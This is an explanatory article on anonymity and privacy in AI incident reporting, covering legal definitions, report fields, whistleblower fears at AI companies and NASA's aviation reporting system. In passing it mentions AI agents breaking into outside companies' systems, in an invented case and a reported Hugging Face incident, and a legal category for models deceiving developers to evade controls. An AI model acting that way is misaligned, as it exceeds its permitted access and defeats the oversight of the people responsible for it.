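# Anonymity and Privacy in AI Incident Reporting

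## What an AI incident report contains and who can be hurt by it

AI incident reporting is the practice of collecting accounts of events in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. Employees, contractors, users, victims, outside researchers and companies may send these accounts to a regulator, the company that built the system, a public database or a neutral third party. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compared reporting systems across nine safety-critical industries and found that they generally serve either learning, so that the same failure does not recur, or accountability, so that whoever caused the harm answers for it.

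The founders of the AI Incident Database, one of the largest public collections, wanted it to do for AI what accident databases had done for aviation, but it depends on news stories. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents in it in March 2025 and accepted a common criticism that press coverage seldom has enough technical detail to help a developer avoid the same mistake. People close to the system usually have that detail, and automatic monitoring does not replace them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Production incidents are mostly service faults, so the figure is only a rough guide to incidents that cause harm.

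People who hold such evidence take a risk in handing it over, and the evidence often exposes somebody else as well.

### Incidents and near misses

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Laws and databases vary in how they distinguish the two.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, reserves the word "incident" for actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* calls an event that is only potentially harmful an "AI hazard". The European Union's AI Act requires reporting of a "serious incident", which also must involve harm that has already happened. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most capable ("frontier") models,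 uses the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event. Three require harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. The AI Incident Database also accepts "near harm", and Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents.

The disagreement matters in practice because near misses are common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. A near miss leaves no victim to complain and usually no news story, so an insider's account may be the only record of it.

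### Two invented cases

Two invented cases show what is at stake for the people involved.

In case A, a developer is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision. During the test, the agent enters an outside company's live system. A contractor sees this in the logs. Eight people, including the contractor, have access to those logs. The developer has told nobody what happened.

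In case B, a user has a long chat log in which a chatbot made the user's mental health crisis worse. The log contains the names of relatives and a doctor.

Case B is an incident under the OECD definition because it involves harm to a person's health. Case A is an incident if the agent damaged or altered something, but if the agent only looked around, the event is a near miss in Wei and Heim's terms and a hazard in the OECD's. Case A also does not clearly match any of the four kinds of event in SB 53, because nobody was hurt and nothing in the facts suggests that the agent deceived its developer. The contractor therefore cannot assume that the law will require anyone to report the event.

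### What a useful report holds

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, contains the closest thing to an international standard, a list of 29 fields derived from 88 candidates in four existing schemes. Seven fields are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the event, supporting material, severity, type of harm, and information about the submitter. The submitter field covers role, email address, affiliation and relation to the incident, and one of its preset answers is that the submitter works in or is affiliated to the organisation that developed or provided the system. The date and the system's name and version are optional. Submitters must therefore give information about themselves even if they don't name the system, although the framework allows others to adapt the list.

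Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that requires the model's name and version, dates (which the reporter may mark as estimated or unknown), and the reporter's surname, first name, affiliation and role. Contact details for follow-up are optional. This is odd, because an investigator with further questions needs a way to reach the reporter, and a name is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

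The law can require much less. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary of SB 53, a report must give the nature of the incident, its date, and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. An official could learn from such a report that something happened, but could hardly work out why.

An investigator needs records to find out why an incident happened. In their monitoring guidelines, Sidhu and colleagues recommend recording inputs, outputs, model version, configuration settings and other metadata, which is data about a file or message (such as its time, device or network address) rather than its content. The investigator can use these records to reconstruct the sequence of events, but nearly every field that helps explain an event can also help identify a person.

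| Field | What an investigator does with it | Whom it can point to |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Repeats the test on the same model | The small team working on an unreleased version |
| Date and time | Matches the report to server records | Staff on duty; the user whose account was active |
| Logs or chat transcript | Rebuilds what happened, step by step | Whoever opened or copied the file; everyone named in it |
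| Harm | Judges how serious and urgent the matter is | A victim with a rare injury or a widely known story |
| Suspected cause | Decides where to look next | The specialist able to recognise that cause |
| Reporter's role | Judges how the reporter could know | The reporter |

Most of these details are indirect identifiers, which don't identify anyone on their own but can in combination. The anonymity set is the group of people who could have sent the report, given the known facts. In case A it starts at eight. If the report gives an exact time when only three of the eight were working, the set falls to three, and the developer's chance of guessing the reporter at random rises from one in eight to one in three. If the report also explains a configuration error that only one of those three had handled, the set falls to one, even though the report names no one. Real guesses are also more accurate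 than random ones, because a manager, for example, may remember who raised the problem in a meeting.

Leaving out the time would make the set larger again, but the receiving body would struggle to match the report to a server record. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same conflict in routine monitoring, where collecting less personal data can leave logs too coarse to trace a failure. They see no general solution and leave organisations to balance the two according to the risk of the system and their legal obligations.

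### Who reports, and what they fear

Employees can contribute the most information about an incident, but they often also risk the most by reporting it. In the industries that Wei and Heim reviewed, a primary reason individuals did not report was fear of being identified and then facing reprisal or damage to their reputation. This fear persisted even in systems where only the reporters knew who they were. For an employee who helped cause the incident, the report may also amount to a confession. A colleague who only witnessed it can still look disloyal for reporting it.

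A contractor, like the one in case A, can lose work without being formally dismissed if the client does not renew the contract. An outside researcher may have found the fault by testing a product in ways its terms of use forbid, and may expect the company to close their account or send a lawyer's letter. Companies also report incidents, and they fear legal consequences and losing an advantage over competitors.

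For users and victims, the danger lies mainly in the evidence. The user in case B could lose control over an intimate record, including who in the family reads it. Some victims never chose to use the system. Richards and colleagues sorted the harmed parties in the AI Incident Database into groups that include job applicants who had to go through AI screening, passers-by, and well-known people impersonated with deepfakes. Such victims may have an injury to report but no log to prove it.

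Researchers have largely not measured how much these fears reduce AI reporting. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, argue that fear of privacy breaches may discourage it, but they inferred this from the design of two public databases and did not survey reporters. They found that anonymous submitters accounted for 96 of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database in May 2024, or about 15%. Submissions there usually consist of published news coverage, so little can be inferred from this figure about insiders with unpublished evidence. Wei and Heim coded 30 articles on AI incident reporting and found that 21 did not discuss whether reporters should be anonymous.

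### Three interests that share the word "privacy"

Privacy in incident reporting involves three interests that discussions often conflate. They belong to different people, and a measure that protects one may do nothing for the others.

The person who sends the report has an interest in keeping their identity secret. In case A, that means hiding which of the eight contractors came forward. Deleting the contractor's name from the report does not hide their identity if the remaining details still fit only one person.

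The privacy of users and bystanders belongs to the people who appear in the evidence. In case B, the relatives and the doctor did not write the report, may not know that it exists and have not agreed to anything. The user can decide to go public under their own name, but that decision does not cover a sister's illness or a doctor's advice mentioned in the log. Even if a receiving body hides the user's identity completely, it can still publish the doctor's name.

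Companies keep secrets for commercial reasons and sometimes for security. The logs in case A may reveal how the developer builds its agents, or how the agent got into the outside company's system. Some of this deserves protection, since publishing how the agent got in could help an attacker. But a developer can also invoke secrecy to hide an embarrassing event, or cite its users' privacy to withhold logs that would embarrass only the developer.

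SB 53 exempts both companies' incident reports and employees' reports from public records requests, so one rule hides the reporter, the people in the evidence and the company from the public. Officials may still share reports with the legislature, the governor and other agencies. Under the statute's text as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, officials must weigh risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security when they do so, but the list does not include risks to reporters or bystanders. CalMatters (2025) reported that even the versions for legislators and the governor may lack material that companies describe as trade secrets. Such redactions could remove the technical cause of a failure but leave in details that identify an employee.

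### Open, confidential and anonymous reporting

The reporter's identity can have three levels of protection, which Wei and Heim define by who knows it.

- In open reporting, the receiving body knows who the reporter is, and others may know too. Under Wei and Heim's strict version, everyone who receives the information also learns its source.
- In confidential reporting, the receiving body knows who the reporter is and keeps it from everyone else.
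- In anonymous reporting, nobody but the reporter knows.

Wei and Heim class "de-identified" reports as anonymous, but the two are worth distinguishing. De-identification means deleting or generalising details in a report so that it no longer identifies a person. A receiving body can do this after learning the reporter's name, but until it does, the reporter depends on the body's staff and the security of its files. An anonymous reporter never has to trust the body with a name, but follow-up questions become difficult or impossible, and Wei and Heim note that such reports may also be less reliable.

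No single level is right for everyone. Mandatory reports by companies are usually open or confidential, and a large developer has little reason to be anonymous to its regulator. The contractor in case A has strong reasons to want anonymity, or at least a receiving body that can keep their identity secret. In case B the level matters less, because the chat log describes its owner so fully that attaching all of it would largely undo a report's anonymity.

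### The stages of a report

A report passes through five stages: the decision to report, the channel, checking, de-identification and release. Identity can leak at any of them.

The contractor decides whether to report before any system can protect them. They weigh the harm of silence against the chance of discovery, and may already leave a trace by opening the log a second time or asking a colleague about it. The channel through which the report travels, such as a web form, an email address, a telephone line or a meeting, can carry metadata that the reporter never meant to send. If the contractor sends the report from a work laptop, the employer may identify them before the receiving body reads it.

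Checking means finding out whether the report is true and what caused the event. At this stage, protecting people conflicts most directly with making the report useful. If an investigator asks the developer in case A for the logs of one particular night, the developer learns that somebody has talked and has only eight people to suspect. Asking for a month of logs reveals less, but the logs take longer to work through. In case B, the investigator may need the provider's own copy of the conversation, and requesting it tells the provider which account is involved.

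Investigators usually de-identify a report after they have finished asking follow-up questions, because they can't contact the reporter once they delete the contact details. The remaining risk is re-identification, which means working out who a de-identified record is about or who wrote it. This risk grows with the amount of detail left in the record.

The last stage is release. Wei and Heim distinguish sharing information with trusted parties from disclosing it to the public or to those affected. The right amount of detail depends on the reader. In case A, the outside company needs to know when and how the agent got in to inspect its own systems. Other developers need to know what kind of safeguard failed. Newspaper readers don't need the hour of the intrusion or the version number, which are the two details most likely to identify the contractor.

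## How fear of being identified changes what gets reported

### The decision to report

A simple model describes the choice facing someone who has seen an AI incident. The person reports it when

expected good of reporting > chance of being identified × cost of being identified

The expected good of reporting is the value the person places on getting the problem dealt with, multiplied by the chance that anyone will act on the report. The harm is whatever may happen to the person once an employer or colleagues know who reported, such as a lost job, a stalled career or hostility at work.

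The contractor in case A saw an AI agent enter an outside company's system. Suppose the contractor values a proper response at 100 on an arbitrary scale and sees a 30% chance of getting one, so the expected benefit of reporting is 30. On the same scale, the harm from losing the contract is 200. If the developer has eight suspects and can only guess, the chance of being identified is one in eight and the expected harm is 25, so the contractor reports. If the report has to include a time that narrows the suspects to three, the expected harm rises to about 67 and the contractor keeps quiet.

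The contractor has to rely on estimates, which may be wrong. If a well-built channel exposes only one reporter in 50, the true expected loss from using it is 4, but a contractor who believes the chance of exposure is 40% will put the loss at 80 and stay silent. People may also make the opposite mistake, trusting a channel that often exposes reporters and using it freely until the first of them loses a job and the others revise their estimates.

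Staff at AI companies have some grounds to fear being identified. In a 2026 collection of cases, AIWI (the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders) relays an account that OpenAI's security team gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, email and documents. The team reportedly used it to compare leaked news stories with internal material and identify which employees had access to the leaked information. The account came from anonymous insiders through the press, and AIWI did not ask the companies in its collection to corroborate such accounts, but an employee deciding whether to report may still take it seriously. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raised a different worry, that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

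People also judge the risk of reporting by what has happened to others. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, which few employees could count on. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch also describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of the executive objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which the executive denies, and outsiders have almost no way to tell who is right.

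A similar dispute followed in the autumn, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One had been a contact for independent evaluators investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, that July. According to Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), a commentary critical of OpenAI, the company said that the three had mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers deny having dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that the dismissals could discourage others from raising concerns. Colleagues could come to see speaking up as riskier even without knowing which side is right.

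The model does not assume that people are selfish. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, dating from 1978 to 2020 and covering 15 industries. At least 87% of these people seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. Fear of retaliation weighed against reporting in more than 40% of the cases, and retaliation followed in 57% to 67%. (The ranges reflect cases where the facts were unclear.)

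Everyone in that sample reported, however, so the figures leave out people whom fear kept from reporting. Only 13% reported anonymously. Beri and Baker attribute this largely to their use of famous cases, since an identified whistleblower makes a better news story. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that people do not want anonymity.

### Why a count of reports is not a count of incidents

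The individual decisions add up to the number of reports that a receiving body gets:

reports received = incidents × share noticed × share reported

Suppose that 1,000 incidents happen in one year, people notice half of them, and they report 10% of those they notice. The receiving body gets 50 reports. The next year there are 800 incidents and people still notice half, but a new confidential channel raises the share they report to 25%. The receiving body now gets 100 reports, twice as many as the year before, although incidents fell by a fifth.

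Working out what share of incidents gets reported requires an independent estimate of how many occur, and such estimates exist for a few kinds of event. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. But such collisions are seldom anybody's fault, so the figure is a poor guide to how often people report events that embarrass their employer. Even the share of AI incidents that people notice is uncertain, since Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for detecting near misses.

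A raw count of reports can also be misleading in company data. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports to more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer fines and material lawsuits, and the amounts were lower. This is consistent with reports letting managers fix problems early, rather than a large number of reports mainly reflecting a large number of problems.

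This is an association, and good management could explain it, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer rules. Even so, it is a reason not to treat a low number of reports as a sign of safety. The same caution applies to comparisons between AI companies. AIWI found 16 cases in which insiders had raised concerns anonymously through journalists, nearly all within a year. Six involved OpenAI and five involved xAI. More may have gone wrong at those two companies, or their staff may have been more willing to talk to the press.

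Fear can also distort the mix of reports. Suppose half the incidents staff notice are caused by technical faults that nobody could have foreseen, and half by managers who released a system despite failed tests. Reporting the second kind means accusing the people who decide on pay and contracts, so staff may report fewer of those incidents.

| Cause | Incidents noticed | Reports if nobody is afraid | Reports if staff fear managers |
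|---|---|---|---|
| Technical fault | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| Management decision | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 45 |

When staff fear being identified, the receiving body gets 45 reports, of which only five (11%) are about management, although management caused half of the incidents. Knowing that staff report fewer than a quarter of incidents would not help the body much, because if it scaled the 45 reports up to 200 incidents, it would estimate that management caused about 22 of them instead of 100. It would probably recommend better software testing, which would not stop managers from overruling the tests.

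It is less clear how far this happens in practice. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that a lack of confidentiality may skew which kinds of events people report, but they do not say by how much. In Stubben and Welch's data, human resources matters, such as harassment and discrimination, made up 54.9% of reports. Workplace safety made up 8.1% and accounting 0.7%, although Congress had required the hotlines because of accounting fraud. These proportions partly reflect how common each problem is, but incentives and public attention may matter too. The accounting share fell after a 2010 law offered rewards for reporting outside the company, and the human resources share peaked in 2017, around the time of the #MeToo movement.

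### What health care, industry and company hotlines add

Wei and Heim's review of safety-critical industries supports the model, in which people act on the perceived chance of exposure. The review found that fear persists even in anonymous systems. It also found that staff can become warier of an organisation's internal system when the law makes the organisation pass on reports with names attached, even if the internal system has never exposed anyone.

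The review gives no figure for how many more reports a hospital or factory receives after it offers anonymity or confidentiality. Comparing the years before and after would also be hard to interpret, because organisations tend to launch a protected channel with training, publicity and an easier form, each of which can raise the number of reports by itself. A better test would introduce the same form and training everywhere but offer anonymity at only some sites, and it would need an independent count of incidents, for the reason given above. Aviation's confidential system has received more than two million reports since 1975, but that total alone cannot show how many more people reported because of the protection.

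Company hotlines provide much larger samples. NAVEX Global, the hotline vendor that supplied Stubben and Welch's data, also publishes benchmarks. Keating (2026), an employment lawyer, cites NAVEX figures from more than two million reports and over 4,000 organisations, alongside other survey data, in *Increased Anonymous Reporting is a Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore*. Keating concludes that anonymous reporting has risen or stayed high in recent years, after an earlier trend towards named reports, and thinks fear of retaliation is the likely reason.

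Anonymous reports may increase because people who would once have given their names are now too frightened to do so, which leaves the receiving body with less information. They may also increase because people who would once have said nothing are now reporting, which gives it more.

The usefulness of anonymous reports depends partly on how recipients respond to them. Hunton and Rose studied how practising members of audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's accounts and its hotline, respond to allegations. According to *Study shows anonymous whistle-blowers less likely to be believed* (2010), directors often took no action on an anonymous allegation, even about a very serious accounting breach, but often committed significant resources when an identical allegation came with a name.

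A company may substantiate (confirm through investigation) a smaller share of anonymous reports than of named ones, even if both are equally likely to be true. Suppose that 60 of every 100 reports are true in each group. The company investigates 90% of the named reports and half of the anonymous ones, and it confirms every true report that it investigates. It will confirm 54 of every 100 named reports and only 30 of every 100 anonymous ones. This gap comes from investigating fewer anonymous reports, so it isn't evidence that anonymous reporters are less truthful. In practice the gap might be wider, because investigators often cannot ask an anonymous reporter for a missing detail.

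Research on second-hand reports is another reason to be wary of rules of thumb about credibility. *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues) analysed more than two million internal reports and found that managers were more likely to believe and act on reports from people who had heard about a problem than from people who had experienced it. In an article for CFO, the researchers put the difference at almost 50%. This is a relative difference, so if managers substantiated 30% of first-hand reports, they would substantiate nearly 45% of second-hand ones. The figure reflects managers' judgements, which are an imperfect measure of whether the reports were true. *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (Stubben and Welch, 2019) supports one possible explanation, that people who report second-hand are less likely to be serving their own interests.

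Second-hand reporting can also make the source harder to identify. If the contractor in case A tells a colleague outside the team about the incident, and the colleague reports it, the developer can no longer assume that the report came from one of the eight people with access to the logs. The anonymity set grows to include everyone who might have heard. But the colleague knows less about what happened, and the contractor has to trust the colleague not to reveal the source.

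### What people who work on AI have said

Several surveys and interview studies have asked AI workers directly about raising concerns, though the quality of their methods varies. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a Movchan Agency poll in which 82% of the AI workers polled had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. More than half (54%) had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity.

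The poll suggests that AI workers expect the harm from speaking up to reach beyond their present job. A contractor who loses a client may find another, but not if the whole industry shuts them out. The 82% is not an estimate of unreported AI incidents, since a worry about an exaggerated accuracy figure would also count. It also doesn't show how many people would stay silent in a protected channel. Anyone who speaks in a meeting is identified at once, so the chance of identification in the model is 100%.

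For *AI Companies*, its campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies about their trust in internal reporting. A large share did not know about their company's internal system or did not understand it. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap. One former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on the whistleblowing process. If so, employees could be exposed just by learning how to report. A respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences", which are hard to prove, rather than dismissal.

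These answers fit the model closely. People who doubt that anyone will act expect reporting to do less good, and people who suspect a trap think they are more likely to be exposed. But AIWI gives no sample size or percentages for these answers, and it is campaigning for changes that the answers support. The companies could supply better evidence. AIWI has asked them to publish how many reports they receive, what proportion are anonymous and how many retaliation complaints they get. When it rated six of the companies, none published such figures.

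A larger survey by AIWI and Coventry University is meant to fill part of the gap. It is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks what stops them from speaking up and which channels they would use. Respondents don't have to name their employer. To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits through verified routes, asks about trivial details that only an insider should know, and looks for contradictory responses.

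The survey, like the channels it covers, may deter people who fear being identified. AIWI says on the survey's web page that it collects no metadata, but also that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey to detect false respondents. AIWI may mean that it keeps nothing that could identify a person. A wary employee might still close the page, and the results would then leave out the most frightened staff. AIWI has promised a report on the findings.

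People also stay silent for reasons other than fear. University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. Many of those interviewed could readily identify risks but lacked the authority, incentives or support to act on them. An anonymous form would not help much if nobody with authority read the reports.

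According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), employees of several leading AI companies discussed their concerns in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, and some had begun to press top executives for a pause in development. Voicing concern about the pace of AI is less likely to identify an employee than reporting a particular incident, because hundreds of employees might share the concern, while only eight people could have seen the logs in case A.

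### Whether anonymity lowers care and accountability

Critics of anonymous reporting say that people make accusations less carefully when they will never have to answer for them. According to Stubben and Welch, managers may fear that anonymous reports will replace conversations, that poor performers about to lose their jobs will file frivolous complaints to gain legal protection, or that the hotline will create documents that a court could demand. Wei and Heim add that anonymous systems may hinder accountability because the reports may be less reliable and hard to follow up.

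An employee who wants protection from dismissal has a reason to give a name, because they generally have to show that the employer knew who made the report. This weakens the complaint about poor performers. Stubben and Welch also found that companies with more reports had fewer fines and lawsuits, which would be surprising if hotlines mostly attracted frivolous complaints. But their result combines named and anonymous reports, so the named ones may account for most of the benefit.

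In Hunton and Rose's study, anonymity reduced accountability among directors, which supports the critics in a different way. A director who ignores an anonymous allegation may never hear of it again, whereas a named reporter can complain when nothing happens. A University of New Hampshire press release, *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010), presented this as a failure of the law that requires anonymous hotlines. The result could equally support requiring directors to record what they did with each allegation.

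The effect of allowing anonymous reports depends on what people would do if they could not report anonymously. Suppose that a receiving body accepts only named reports, gets 40 a year and confirms 20 of them. It then allows anonymous reports. Twenty people who would have given their names now report anonymously, and so do 30 who would have stayed silent. The body confirms 10 of its 20 named reports and 15 (30%) of its 50 anonymous ones. It has 25 confirmed incidents instead of 20, but it has to examine 70 reports instead of 40, and its overall confirmation rate has dropped from 50% to 36%. If only five silent people had come forward instead of 30, it would have had 25 anonymous reports and fewer than 18 confirmed incidents in all, down from 20 when it required names.

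The balance also varies with the kind of report. An anonymous tip about the intrusion in case A is fairly easy to check, because the logs exist whoever sent it. An anonymous claim that a manager told the team to keep the intrusion quiet may rest on one person's memory of a conversation, and investigators cannot find that person to question them. Fear is most likely to suppress reports that blame management, and these may also be the hardest for investigators to use without a name.

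## Confidential reporting through a body that is not the regulator

Investigators usually get a better account of an incident if they can phone the reporter, but the reporter has to trust whoever holds the phone number. In the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), an organisation with no power to punish anyone holds the number and returns it to the reporter once its questions are answered. ASRS has worked this way since 1976. Proposals for AI incident reporting often use it as a model, although a railway programme with the same design has struggled.

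### Why NASA receives the reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

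The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. According to *ASRS*, a NASA paper, the FAA quickly recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from reporting. A pilot who reported flying too low would be admitting a violation to the agency that could suspend their licence. The FAA therefore asked NASA to run the programme. NASA does not regulate airlines, and it wanted the data for its research on human error.

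NASA cannot fine anyone, so it has nothing to gain from getting people to admit violations. It also has less reason than a regulator to discourage reports. Wei and Heim note that regulators may avoid inviting reports that would reflect badly on their own work. To limit conflicts of interest, NASA bars the reporting system's analysts, researchers and managers from also working for the FAA or the airlines.

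NASA's independence depends partly on the FAA's agreement to limit its own powers, because handing the files to NASA would achieve little if the FAA could demand to see them. Under the FAA circular that governs the system, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not seek information that might reveal who was involved, and NASA will not release it. A federal regulation also forbids the FAA from using these reports, or anything derived from them, in enforcement, unless they concern accidents or crimes.

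The system also depends on funding from the regulator, the FAA. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to the White House budget office, puts the cost of processing reports at about $3 million a year. When NASA invited public comments on the programme that year, some pilots worried about cuts, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by AOPA, a pilots' association. AOPA understood the request to be a routine review.

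### What happens to a report

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA circular describe the process, which runs roughly as follows.

1. The reporter completes a form online or on paper. The top section, called the identification strip, holds the reporter's name, address and telephone numbers, with the type and date of the event. The rest of the form describes what happened.
2. NASA stamps the report with the date and time. Two analysts screen it within five working days, looking for accidents, crimes and hazards that call for an urgent warning.
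3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up anything the account leaves out.
4. Analysts combine reports of the same event and code the details under standard categories, so that researchers can search for them.
5. NASA returns the stamped strip to the reporter and keeps no copy.
6. Analysts delete or generalise anything that could identify a person or company. NASA then publishes selected reports in an online database and destroys the originals.

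NASA's *Confidentiality*, a page about the railway version of the system, gives a short example of the deletion step. In the original account, a train enters a 30 mph zone at 32 mph. The published version has no train number, stations, milepost or actual speeds, but the analyst has added that the train was 2 mph over the limit. A safety researcher still has the fact that matters most. (Whether a well-informed reader could identify the author of such an account is a separate problem, which belongs with de-identification.)

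Most reports never appear in the database. It held about 220,500 in September 2022, when NASA had received nearly two million. Part of the gap comes from merging several accounts of one event, and part comes from selection. NASA (2017) lists serious events, such as near mid-air collisions and loss of control, that analysts always code in full. For the rest, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, analysts choose subjectively which full accounts to include. Therefore, nobody can use the database to calculate how often something happens.

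If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and sends an alert to whoever can fix it. In 2023 it alerted Los Angeles airport to a problem with taxiway markings and signs. The airport said the area met the standards but agreed to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. NASA could not have ordered the work. NASA also warns users of *ASRS Database Online* that it does not check whether reports are true, but the airport could inspect the markings itself.

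### What the identification strip does

The strip lets a report be confidential at first and close to anonymous afterwards. While NASA holds the strip, an analyst can ask why the pilot misread the chart or whether the crew was tired. Once the agency has returned it, deleted the other identifying details and destroyed the original report, NASA's files no longer connect the account to a person, so a thief or a lawyer with a court order would not find the name there.

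After NASA returns the identification strip, it can no longer contact the reporter. If similar reports arrive months later, analysts cannot ask the first pilot whether the same faulty instrument was involved. Reporters also have to trust NASA with their identity until it returns the strip.

The returned strip is a receipt as well. The FAA may learn of a violation from another source, such as a controller, and open a case against the pilot. The pilot can then produce the stamped strip to prove that they filed a report, without showing the FAA what was in it. The FAA treats filing as a sign of a constructive attitude and will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if

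- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years; and
- the person filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace on 1 June and files a report on 6 June. The FAA can still record a violation, but it waives the penalty, so the pilot keeps flying and pays no fine. If the pilot knew of the mistake at once but filed on 20 June, the waiver would not apply. The waiver also would not cover a second mistake two years later, because the first finding would still count.

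The system does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA sends accident reports to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, and it sends reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department. It leaves the names in both kinds of report. The form has a warning not to report these events to NASA, but a reporter who overlooks it loses the protection that other reporters get.

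### Learning and accountability

These exclusions follow from the system's purpose. To learn why a crew descended too early, an investigator needs the crew to admit confusion, tiredness or a skipped check, and crew members are more likely to admit these things if nobody can use the admission against them. Holding someone responsible requires a named person and evidence that an authority can use. If one organisation uses the same reports for both purposes, each penalty gives future reporters a reason to withhold information.

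Wei and Heim found that systems with both aims are rare because each aim calls for different design choices, and they suggest that separate systems may be necessary. In *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Hooey (2021), the system's director, describes ASRS as concerned with why something happened rather than who did it, and states that it is neither a whistleblowing nor an enforcement system.

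Accountability can improve safety too. Wei and Heim cite a study in which laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average, possibly because the laws deterred unsafe practices. A purely confidential system would not put that pressure on companies. Aviation combines some accountability with confidentiality by keeping the FAA's inspections and penalties alongside NASA's reports, with a barrier between them. The drawback is that NASA may hold a detailed account of a serious violation that the FAA never learns about.

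Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that the precise goal of reporting security incidents involving AI agents remains undefined. Reports might help engineers reproduce a failure, or they might supply evidence for audits and liability claims. Someone deciding whether to report would want to know which use to expect.

### Aviation's record

By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. It now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 in the early days. The FAA stated in its 2021 circular that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. The FAA is a partner in the programme, and it can't count breaches that nobody discovered, but if NASA had exposed a pilot, that would have been hard to hide from a community that files so many reports.

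In its 2025 filing, NASA expected to receive roughly 126,000 aviation reports in a year. About 107,100 of these, or 85%, would come through airlines that forward reports from their own internal programmes, so those reporters would already have told somebody at work. About 18,900 would come directly to NASA. That is still a large number, and it is better evidence than the total of how many people trust NASA enough to report to it themselves.

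NASA acknowledges that nobody knows how many crashes the system has prevented. Its value is easier to see in specific repairs, such as the taxiway marking, and in procedural changes that drew on its reports.

### The railway version

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates US railways, began piloting the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) in 2007. NASA has processed its reports since 2010, using nearly the same steps as in aviation. But only 23 of almost 800 railroads had joined by August 2022, according to *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), a review by GAO, the congressional audit office. Those 23 railroads covered about 23% of eligible employees and included none of the seven largest freight railroads.

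The main difference is that a pilot can report to NASA without the airline's consent, while a railway worker can use C3RS only if the employer has signed an agreement with the FRA and any unions involved. In these agreements, the railroad promises, subject to conditions, not to discipline workers for the mistakes they report.

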